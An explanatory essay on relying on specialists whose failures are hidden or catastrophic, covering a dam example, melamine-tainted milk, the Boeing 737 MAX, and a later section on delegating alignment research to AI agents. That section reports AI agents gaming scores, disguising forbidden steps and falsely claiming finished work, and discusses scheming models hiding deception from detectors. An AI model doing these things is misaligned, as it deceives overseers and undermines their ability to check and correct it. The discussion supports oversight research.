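A client may have no better option than one with a 27% chance of disaster. For example, suppose a town lies below an old dam that needs replacing, and a flood would do $1 billion of damage. The only contractor has a 90% chance of getting each of three hidden properties right. The town's own engineers are less experienced and would have an 80% chance for each, so their dam would have a 51% chance of holding. The town could also wait five years while its engineers study the problem, then hire the contractor with better instructions. This would raise the chance for each property to 97%, but the old dam might fail in the meantime.

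If building costs are small enough to ignore, the expected flood damage is:

| | Old dam has a 2% chance of failing each year | Old dam has an 8% chance of failing each year |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the contractor now | $271 million | $271 million |
| Use the town's engineers now | $488 million | $488 million |
| Wait five years, then hire the contractor | $175 million | $398 million |

Waiting is best if the old dam has less than about a 4.4% chance of failing each year. Above that, hiring the contractor now is best. The hidden properties are the same in both cases, so the town can't decide just by knowing they exist. Waiting also helps only if someone uses the time well. If the contractor's chances stayed at 90%, waiting would raise the expected damage to $341 million even with the safer old dam.

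If the flood would do $10 billion of damage instead, every figure in the table would be ten times as large and the best choice would stay the same. The size of the disaster matters when the client can pay to avoid it altogether. Suppose the town could move to higher ground for $200 million. With the safer old dam, waiting is slightly cheaper than moving if a flood would cost $1 billion, but moving is much cheaper if a flood would cost $2 billion. The severity of a failure is therefore a strong reason to give up the project, if that removes the danger, but a much weaker reason to do the work oneself.

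Averages can also mislead a client who gets only one attempt. An insurer that covers a thousand dams can make up for a few floods with the premiums from the rest, but a town below one of those dams can't. After a failure that killed everyone, there would be no later gains to offset the loss.

### When use corrects mistakes

The town would find its choice easier if it could learn from its mistakes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when professionals learn to make judgements that others can trust. Klein had studied firefighters who quickly made good decisions, and Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting bad ones. Although they came from opposing schools, they agreed that skill needs an environment with reliable cues, long practice, and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

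Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can sometimes spot a life-threatening infection before blood tests come back positive. They have seen many sick babies and soon learn whether they were right. People who make long-term forecasts in finance or politics get feedback that is late, sparse and ambiguous, but they may feel just as confident. Kahneman and Klein concluded that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

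They also found that professionals are usually skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. A client shouldn't assume that someone who is good at finding common faults will also find a rare fatal one.

Some feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often suspected that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and the patients did fall ill, because his unwashed hands carried the infection from one to the next.

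Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes similar problems with products. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. This failed with leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people's health in ways that took decades to show. It can also fail because someone hides the problem. In one of his examples, an executive pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. They make the software fail silently, so the executive loses the information needed to fix it.

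Even a quick and obvious failure may not reveal its cause. In Wentworth's example, a hundred workers each make one part of a product, and his remedy is to punish every worker for a failure as if their own part had been faulty. This works well only if the product usually succeeds, because one worker's extra care makes a difference only when the other 99 parts are all sound. If each worker gets their part right 99% of the time, that happens only 37% of the time. A $100 fine then gives each worker only a $37 incentive to get their part right, compared with $99 if the workers were 99.99% reliable. The company would also have to pay workers more to accept the risk of being fined for someone else's mistake.

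The client also has to survive the failure. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says that the ritual lets people see distant enemies. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which adviser is right, and the obvious test would cause an explosion in his own yard.

Wentworth considered the objection that organisations hide problems all the time and humanity is still here. He answered that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century technology. This explains why past mistakes were survivable, but it also means we can't learn much from the past about how often an unsurvivable one would occur.

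Some readers thought Wentworth drew the line between success and failure too sharply, since feedback comes in degrees and people can often turn a hard problem into one they can experiment on. Even when the first critical attempt must succeed, people can learn beforehand. Engineers can test a small model of a dam to destruction without flooding anyone, though the model may not fail in the same way as the real dam. Wentworth expects AI alignment to lack safe feedback on the failures that matter most.

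Kahneman and Klein recommend a quick exercise called a *premortem*. Before starting, the team imagines that the project has been a disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. This encourages people to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. It won't reveal a fault that nobody in the room could have thought of.

### Melamine in Chinese milk

In 2008 several hundred thousand children in China fell ill after drinking infant formula that had passed its protein tests. Buyers of raw milk wanted to know its protein content, partly to catch suppliers who added water. As IRGC's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010) explains, the standard tests measured nitrogen instead. Protein contains nitrogen, but so does melamine, an industrial chemical that is used to make plastics and is about 67% nitrogen by mass.

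Laboratories usually multiply the nitrogen in milk by 6.38 to estimate the protein. A gram of melamine therefore looks like about 4.3 grams of protein. Suppose a litre of milk contains 32 grams of protein, and a supplier replaces a fifth of it with water. The protein falls to about 26 grams, but 1.5 grams of melamine will bring the test result back to 32.

*The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) describes a fraud in which people added melamine to diluted milk at collecting stations. Companies received complaints about sick babies with discoloured urine as early as December 2007, and the first child died on 1 May 2008. The public learned of the problem only in September, when a newspaper reported that 14 infants who had drunk the same brand had kidney stones.

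The number of known cases then rose quickly, mainly because people had started to look for them. On 12 September the government had counted 432 cases. Ten days later, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2008), nearly 40,000 children had sought treatment. By December, after doctors had screened 22.4 million people, the count was 294,000, with 51,900 admitted to hospital and six deaths. Even this count may be too low. Gossner and colleagues cite a group of 2,085 children in which 348 had stones, but only a quarter of those 348 had symptoms.

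Laboratories could detect melamine once someone asked them to test for it, so it wasn't strictly a hidden property. Investigators soon found it in the products of 22 formula makers. Melamine had already caused kidney failure in pets in South Korea in 2004 and in the United States in 2007, and in the American case people had deliberately added it to a pet food ingredient. The formula makers and inspectors could have tested for it if they had taken those cases seriously.

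Feedback exposed the fraud only after babies had fallen ill. Among 25 children with stones in one study, the typical child had been drinking contaminated formula for eight months. Handling the first complaints better would have spared many of them.

In 2010 an international meeting agreed on the first global limits for melamine, as AP's *UN Food Safety Meeting Sets Melamine Limit* reports. The limit for powdered infant formula is 1 milligram per kilogram, while some of the contaminated formula had contained more than 2,500. The limit blocks one way of cheating the nitrogen test, but a supplier could still try another nitrogen-rich chemical. Measuring protein directly would prevent that, though a supplier might then cheat on something else.

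### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the milk case, the people who knew about the fraud had strong reasons to hide it. The Boeing 737 MAX had a fatal defect despite a long and detailed approval process, much of which the regulator had delegated to the manufacturer.

The MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres these tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down again. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had two, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and would do so again after the pilots corrected it.

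The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work for it. These employees know the plane better than the FAA does, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. During development, Boeing made the MCAS software about four times as powerful, and the FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't learn of the change. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about MCAS.

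Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and respond within seconds. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reported that Boeing's simulator tests hadn't included a faulty sensor. In a real flight, such a fault would set off several alarms at once, making the problem much harder to recognise. According to *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, designers of any widely used product should expect many users to be inattentive or not at their best. The MAX's pilots were trained professionals, but most had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

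Test flights were unlikely to reveal the defect by chance. If a fault causes one crash in 250,000 flights, 2,000 test flights have less than a 1% chance of revealing it. But an engineer who fed a false sensor reading into a simulator could have seen the effect in an afternoon.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had nearly brought the plane down the day before. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had helped the crew regain control, but their report didn't make the danger clear, and the plane took off again the next morning.

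Investigators recovered the flight data within days, and the FAA warned pilots about the fault in early November. In December an FAA analysis estimated that the defect could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor fault, killing 157 people. Its crew had switched off the motor that MCAS controlled, as the warning advised, but at that speed they couldn't move the tail surface enough by hand.

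Regulators around the world grounded the MAX only after that. It stayed out of service in the United States for about 20 months, and the grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. The new software compares readings from both sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event.

The main cause of the Lion Air crash was clear soon afterwards, but the same defect killed more people four months later. The FAA had relied on an untested assumption that pilots could manage until the repair was ready. As with Grenfell Tower, people at the manufacturer also knew things that the people responsible for safety didn't.

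### Why flying is still safe

Despite the MAX, commercial aviation has one of the best safety records of any dangerous activity. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that from 1968 to 1977 one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a plane. From 2018 to 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, even though both MAX crashes happened in those years. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. Those accidents killed 244 people on board. One Air India crash in June 2025 killed 241 of the people on board, so a single year's deaths are a poor guide to the trend.

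Almost none of these passengers could judge whether their plane was safe. They are the ignorant clients in Wentworth's argument, and their lives are at stake. Their safety depends mostly on how the industry discovers and responds to failures.

A plane crash is hard to hide or ignore. Recorders preserve flight data and the pilots' voices, and official investigators look for causes rather than criminal guilt. Regulators can then order every airline to repair the same part, so one accident can lead to changes in thousands of planes. The pilots also share the passengers' risk, so they have a strong reason to report anything that worries them.

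Aviation gets only a small part of its safety information from crashes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses. The FAA gives people who report promptly some protection from penalties. A near miss can reveal the same weakness as a crash without killing anyone, but someone has to read the report in time, as the flight before the Lion Air crash shows.

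Airliners also have backups for most critical systems. Regulators want any one system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm that rate by flying, because a thousand planes that each flew 4,000 hours a year would need 250 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often a part and its backup would fail together, which requires them to look carefully for shared causes. Boeing gave up most of this protection when it let MCAS rely on a single sensor.

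The industry learned many of these lessons from fatal accidents. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in the air near Italy. Its operator grounded the fleet, made dozens of changes based on guesses about the cause, and resumed flights in March. Another Comet broke up two weeks later. Engineers then put a whole cabin in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure, simulating one flight after another, until the metal cracked. They published what they had learned about metal fatigue, and other manufacturers used it to build safer planes.

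The two crashes killed 56 people, but the engineers, the airlines and the rest of the public survived to benefit from the tank test. Aviation could learn this way because each failure was small compared with the whole industry. A client who would not survive a first failure can use some of the same methods, such as backups and tests of single parts, but can't count on an investigation afterwards.

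Even the aviation industry learns much more slowly about harm that leaves no wreckage. Some crew members believe that engine fumes have leaked into cabin air and damaged their health. Researchers have argued about this for decades, because headaches and fatigue have many causes and flight recorders don't track them.

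## Delegating AI safety research to AI

Wentworth discussed chairs and refrigerators to address whether people could use AI systems to make later AI systems safe, and then judge the results. The safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, calls this the main plan of many AI companies. The developer is the client and an AI system is the specialist. The most important property is whether the next system will still act as people intend once it is powerful enough to do great harm.

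### One generation at a time

In his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Leike proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment in March 2022. In business, the term means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he wrote that he had once pictured a single solution to the whole problem, which seemed dauntingly hard. He now thought people only needed to build an automated alignment researcher that could help them with the rest.

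The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that anyone who could build a safe *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person, could also build a safe AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building the research AI may be possible even if building a safe superintelligence is too hard for people alone. Carlsmith also worries that if AI systems do most of the work of making AI more powerful, a small number of human researchers may not keep up with the safety problems. His version of the plan doesn't require people to hand over the research completely, since they could keep reviewing it and step in when they found a problem.

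*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes the plan as a chain. Developers start with Agent 0, which they have confirmed is not *scheming*, meaning that it isn't strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Agent 0 and human researchers study its successor, Agent 1, and produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the chance that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that chance is high enough, the developers put Agent 1 to work on assessing Agent 2, and so on. At first people choose the research questions and weigh the evidence. Later the agents do more of both, and people act more like a foundation reviewing the research it funds.

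Shah argues for such a chain, taking the pace of AI progress as given. Suppose developers have systems twice as smart as people and must align systems four times as smart. If they have failed to align the first systems, more research by people alone probably won't be enough. If they have succeeded, those systems can help align the next ones, which should improve the odds.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose developers have to align ten generations in a row, with a 95% chance of success each time. They get through all ten about 60% of the time. If each aligned generation helps enough to halve the next one's chance of failure, they get through about 90% of the time. But if each generation is harder to align than the last and the extra help doesn't make up for it, they do worse than 60%. Shah's argument therefore depends on how useful the help is.

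It also omits a third possibility. The first systems might produce research containing mistakes that neither they nor people notice, even if the systems aren't hostile. The developers would then release the next system believing it was safe.

### How the plan could fail without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues focus on this third possibility. They set aside sabotage by the agents. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next system, because the developers would at least know they had failed.

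Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's distinction between *crisp* and *fuzzy* tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear test of success that experts agree on, while a fuzzy task does not. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because it is hard to specify exactly what makes an answer right, but people do it reliably. Deciding what a research paper implies is also fuzzy, and people often get it wrong in consistent ways. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like this *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*.

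Much of the work of making AI more capable has clear feedback. Developers train a model, score it on a standard test, change the training and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely test the property they care about most, which is how a powerful system behaves when it could do serious harm. Instead, they use proxies, such as measuring how honestly a model answers test questions, studying weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, or looking for warning signs in a model's internal workings. Someone then has to judge what these results imply about a stronger system in a situation nobody has tested.

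Even a task that looks crisp contains some of these judgements. An agent searching for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, what situation to put the model in and how to interpret its response. One critic of Leike's ideas for supervising fuzzy work argued that an agent writing code for an experiment also makes dozens of small choices, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, and thought there would be too many to double-check.

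Human scientists also make mistakes of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They abandoned the idea after an 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could keep testing their ideas safely. In alignment, a mistake might become apparent only after developers had released a dangerous system.

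This part of the argument applies equally to research by people. To show that delegation makes things worse, Bowkis and colleagues need reasons to think that AI mistakes will be harder to catch.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Their first reason is that training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so any mistakes that survive training will tend to be ones the judges overlook.

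Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in a large body of work, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training on the reviewers' judgements removes 75 of those 80 and none of the others. The agent now makes 25 mistakes, and the reviewers catch five of them, or 20% instead of 80%. The 20 that get through are the same as before, so the training hasn't made the finished research worse. But reviewers who find five mistakes where they used to find 80 may trust the work far more than they should. Training could also reward new mistakes that look convincing, and then more than 20 would get through.

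Agents may also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", a filename the model being tested can read. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never think to look. Less obvious clues could also reveal the test to the model, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from features that people don't notice.

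Agents can also produce research much faster than people can read it, so reviewers might fall behind, as they did at the software company that set out to double its output. Eventually agents may design the measures that other agents try to score well on, and one flawed measure could then spoil a whole line of research. Some solutions may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

These are mostly predictions, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI work are fairly easy to catch. Research done by AI should be easier to check in some ways, because a reviewer can rerun an agent from the same starting point, read a record of everything it did, or ask it the same question a hundred times. The argument also compares AI research with human research of the same kind, and nobody has yet measured how many mistakes reviewers miss in each.

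### Ten papers and one assumption

The developers could reach the wrong conclusion even if every paper were sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent writing ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor isn't scheming. Together, the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

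Suppose the developers initially think there is a 50% chance that the new system is scheming. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the ten results together are 1,024 times as likely for a safe system as for a scheming one, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the experiments would look just as reassuring for a scheming system as for a safe one. The chance of scheming is then nearly 5%, about fifty times as high. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change that figure. A study that cut the chance that the theory is wrong from 5% to 1% would reduce the chance of scheming to about 1%.

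The calculation applies Goldman's argument about a guru's followers to experiments instead of people. It is easy in this example because we know what the papers share. In practice, researchers may notice that two papers use the same technique but miss an assumption that everyone in the field takes for granted. Agents trained on the same data may have the same blind spots, and so may the people who review them. Some connections appear only in groups of three or more papers, even when no two of them seem related.

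The connections can also change. Many papers might assume that a model can't interfere with its own training. That assumption could hold for every model so far but fail for the next one, which would make all those papers unreliable at once.

Developers might try to avoid the problem by asking an agent to pick the few most important papers. They would have less evidence to combine, but would have to trust the agent's judgement of importance. Bowkis and colleagues think methods from safety engineering may help, such as diagrams that show which evidence depends on which assumptions. These diagrams still leave out any assumption that nobody has noticed.

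### Two remedies and their limits

If people can't reliably judge how well a task was done, they can't train an agent to do it well just by rewarding answers they like. Bowkis and colleagues consider two other ways to train the agent.

One approach is *generalisation*, which means training the agent on easier tasks and relying on that training to carry over to harder ones. For example, developers might want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to score. An agent that predicts them well may have learned a lot about what makes models honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, it may only have learned how models behave in those tests. The developers can't directly check which has happened, because they can't reliably judge the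 experiments it designs.

Carlsmith suggests studying how skills carry over between levels of difficulty. If people can grade physics problems at levels one and two but not at level three, they can train an AI system on level one and test it on level two. A good result is some evidence that the system will also do well at level three. One commenter pointed out that this test would not distinguish an agent that has learned to find good answers from one that has learned to find answers that look good to people. Both will do well at the first two levels, where people can tell good answers from bad ones, and the quality of their answers may differ only at level three.

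Some people expect training on a wide range of checkable tasks to also improve work on fuzzy ones, and current models do write well. Bowkis and colleagues don't find the good writing very reassuring, because people are good at judging writing and can train models on it directly.

The other remedy is *scalable oversight*, which uses methods such as AI assistance to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Many of these methods split a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until they reach a point a person can settle. Leike's example of a model that flags a possible bug for a programmer is a simple form of the same idea.

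Some of the smaller questions will still be hard to settle. For example, someone might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a new system, and experts could disagree. Splitting up the work helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues regard whether they are as an open question for alignment research. Carlsmith similarly doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the job divided into small pieces and AI systems debating each one.

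Someone also has to combine the answers. Debate works most naturally when the pieces form a logical argument, so that one bad step defeats the conclusion. But a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on each other, as in the example of the ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods have no satisfactory way of combining such probabilities.

### Starting with work that experiments can check

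Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest and can come first. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate only requires checking whether a number went up. Ordinary science is harder, because people have to interpret experiments, but they can run more if they disagree. The hardest is what he calls *conceptual* research, where neither experiments nor formal methods help much and people can only think and argue about it. His examples include philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement.

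A brilliant idea isn't necessarily conceptual in this sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but astronomers could test its predictions about Mercury.

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary science with unusually convenient experiments. An AI researcher can read and change every part of a model and repeat an experiment quickly, whereas a neuroscientist has limited access to a living brain. He proposes automating this experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, agents could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of oversight catch them. They could also run simulated societies, ask AI systems to predict what will happen, and compare the predictions with the results.

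Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues on more than their conclusions suggest. He accepts that combining the evidence into a safety assessment is partly conceptual, and this is one of the tasks that worries Bowkis and colleagues most. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first good automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. Bowkis and colleagues stress that the experiments use proxies, and that someone must still decide what the results imply about a more powerful system.

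A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought he underestimated how much ordinary science depends on judgement. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a signalling chemical, and found two measurements, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Both were repeatable, but the commenter believed one rested on a false assumption about what was being measured. Repeating the experiments wouldn't reveal such an error, so somebody had to think of it.

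Carlsmith replied that experiments could test the explanation once somebody had suggested it. The commenter answered that this works for an AI system's claim that something is missing from an analysis, but not for a claim that nothing is missing. A reader had made the same objection to Christiano about software bugs.

Carlsmith is also reassured by the prospect that biologists, engineers and AI companies will need to judge fuzzy AI research too, and will spend heavily on learning how. Another commenter doubted this, because clients can often pay by results. Someone could give an AI system $100,000 and promise it a reward if it turned the money into $1 billion and a year of checks found nothing illegal. The client would need lawyers and accountants but wouldn't have to know whether a business plan was good. If most industries can wait for results, they may never develop the methods that alignment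 research needs.

Formal proof is the other kind of checking Carlsmith favours. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language that lets a computer check every step, so the reader only has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted proved. Proofs in ordinary prose are less dependable, even though mathematics is one of the most clear-cut subjects. Bowkis and colleagues cite AI-written proofs that, like Kempe's, were compelling but false.

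Before a computer could check a proof that an AI system is safe, someone would have to write an exact definition of "safe". Developers writing that definition would have the same trouble Wentworth had with his refrigerator. Formal proof is therefore more useful for narrower jobs, such as checking a program used in an experiment.

### Garbage in, garbage out

Clymer addresses the worry that an AI system trained by confused people will repeat their confusion. Yudkowsky raised it in the comments on Clymer's earlier essay, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025). Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a foundation in 2020 that is wrongly confident that human-level AI will not arrive until around 2050. The foundation holds a contest for the best criticism of its views, and its judges give the prize to someone who argues that the risk from AI is even smaller than they thought. If the foundation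 trains an AI system on these judges' approval, how could the system learn to tell them they are wrong?

Clymer suggests grading how an agent reasons instead of whether its conclusion sounds right. Graders would look at how it changes its mind in response to new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid topics like gun control. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways and have them research and debate important decisions as a panel.

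To test the method, developers could leave out all training data from after 2020 and see whether the agents predict later events and rediscover later research. This is one of the strongest parts of the proposal, because people who couldn't have made the discoveries can still recognise them now. Clymer thinks developers should follow the agents' advice if it is better than the conclusions people would otherwise reach, even if it isn't perfect.

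The proposal requires that the agents not be seriously misaligned to begin with and not become so as their work gets harder. Clymer accepts that an agent seeking only approval could appear to seek the truth during training and stop doing so later. He therefore thinks human researchers should concentrate on detecting and preventing serious misalignment in systems about as capable as people.

In the earlier discussion, Clymer had described a chain that starts with an AI system simulating Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of it then help build a simulation that can do six months of work, then twelve, and eventually decades. He thought each step would be small enough for the earlier copies to check. A critic objected that many short periods of work don't add up to a long one, because some thinking has to happen in order and each copy can pass on only a limited amount. The critic said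 that Ought, a research organisation, had tried something similar with little success. Clymer agreed that the scheme was inefficient and said he had meant it as an illustration. He expected real systems to learn mostly from tasks with checkable answers, with some final training on harder ones.

The critic then asked why anyone should trust that skill at checkable tasks would carry over to alignment. Clymer answered that developers could train agents to imitate how people improve their opinions over time. If the agents responded to evidence as reasonably as the best human researchers and weren't seriously misaligned, he expected their conclusions to be roughly as good as those the researchers would reach with much more time.

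His test on past discoveries provides more evidence about the agents' ability than about whether they will be honest when nobody can check. One commenter thought an agent would know when it had moved from problems with known answers to original research, unless developers severely restricted what it knew. The panel could also give false reassurance, because agents trained in slightly different ways on much the same data are likely to share some mistakes, like the ten papers.

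Another critic asked what developers would do if they caught an agent planning to deceive them. Training it to stop might only teach it to hide the plan, and the developers might not be able to tell which had happened. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and using a second to check whether the deception was gone. He agreed that this would be tricky. This approach works only if the agent hasn't also learned to fool the second method.

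### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a large test of automated alignment research. The study involved researchers at Anthropic and used the company's models. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that standard tests already measure, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistakes and revealing private information.

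For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small, freely available model. They read the existing research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and saw the score. They kept trying for up to two days and shared their results with each other. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. Another program rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

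Chen and colleagues hid one test for each behaviour from the agents. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the model's score on the hidden test. The improvements held when they applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When agents worked on only one test for a behaviour, the improvement didn't carry over. This supports using several different proxies, since an agent that must do well on all of them has less chance of exploiting the quirks of one.

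The agents also did better than human researchers on all seven behaviours for which the two could be compared. The 28 researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the scores, and Chen and colleagues don't treat their results and the agents' as directly comparable. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores typically varied by 3 points through luck, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The secret tests and the audit are better evidence that the agents found something useful.

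Another experiment came closer to the plan of using each generation to align the next. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable according to a general index. Its best method scored 65% on the audit of the ten behaviours, while the released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment training. The agent had also been trying to raise this same audit score, so the result provides little evidence about behaviour that the audit didn't cover.

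A monitor found cheating in 39 of the main study's 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it disguised a forbidden step or built training data that imitated the test. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from cheating. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised, and the final check on suspicious cases used the same model as the agents. A model may overlook the same things in another copy's work as in its own. The agents also weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that other agents might.

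They say that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to judge, and cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating it. They didn't test whether the improvements last through extended training on other tasks. Some failures have no standard test because they are new or rare, so agents would have no score to improve. Other failures may appear only after days of work, which would make each experiment much slower.

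The study is good evidence for the first part of Carlsmith's proposal, that agents can usefully do alignment research when experiments give a clear answer. It provides less evidence about the second part, because people did the fuzzier parts of the job before the agents began. They decided which ten behaviours mattered, and chose and validated the tests.

### Impossible tasks and false claims

Agents that misreport their work would make the plan harder. Companies publish some figures on this in *system cards*, which describe how they tested a new model. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from 2026. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 an impossible coding task, it falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

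The two figures measure different behaviour, so they can't show which model is more honest. They also come from tasks that no honest agent could complete, and the rates on ordinary work should be much lower. Both companies have released newer models since, which may behave better or worse.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes similar problems in everyday use. He says AI systems often exaggerate what they have done, fail to mention problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. He is describing his own experience and gives no overall rate, but the pattern is worrying for alignment research, which includes many such tasks.

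Impossible tasks are useful because the client knows in advance that any claim of success is false. A developer could mix a few into an agent's normal work to estimate how often it lies about finishing, without checking its other work. The estimate would be too low if the agent learned to recognise these tasks. It would also miss honest mistakes, which mainly worry Bowkis and colleagues.

They propose other experiments for those. One group of researchers could instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another group, with help from AI, tried to find them. This would show which kinds of error get past each method of review. Researchers could also give agents the notes from a finished project whose results came out after the agents' training ended, ask them to continue the project, and compare their conclusions with the actual results.

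A third experiment would use questions that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for a layperson. Researchers could give laypeople different kinds of AI help and see whose answers came closest to the expert's. If one kind of help worked well across many subjects, developers would have some reason to try it on alignment research that no expert can judge.
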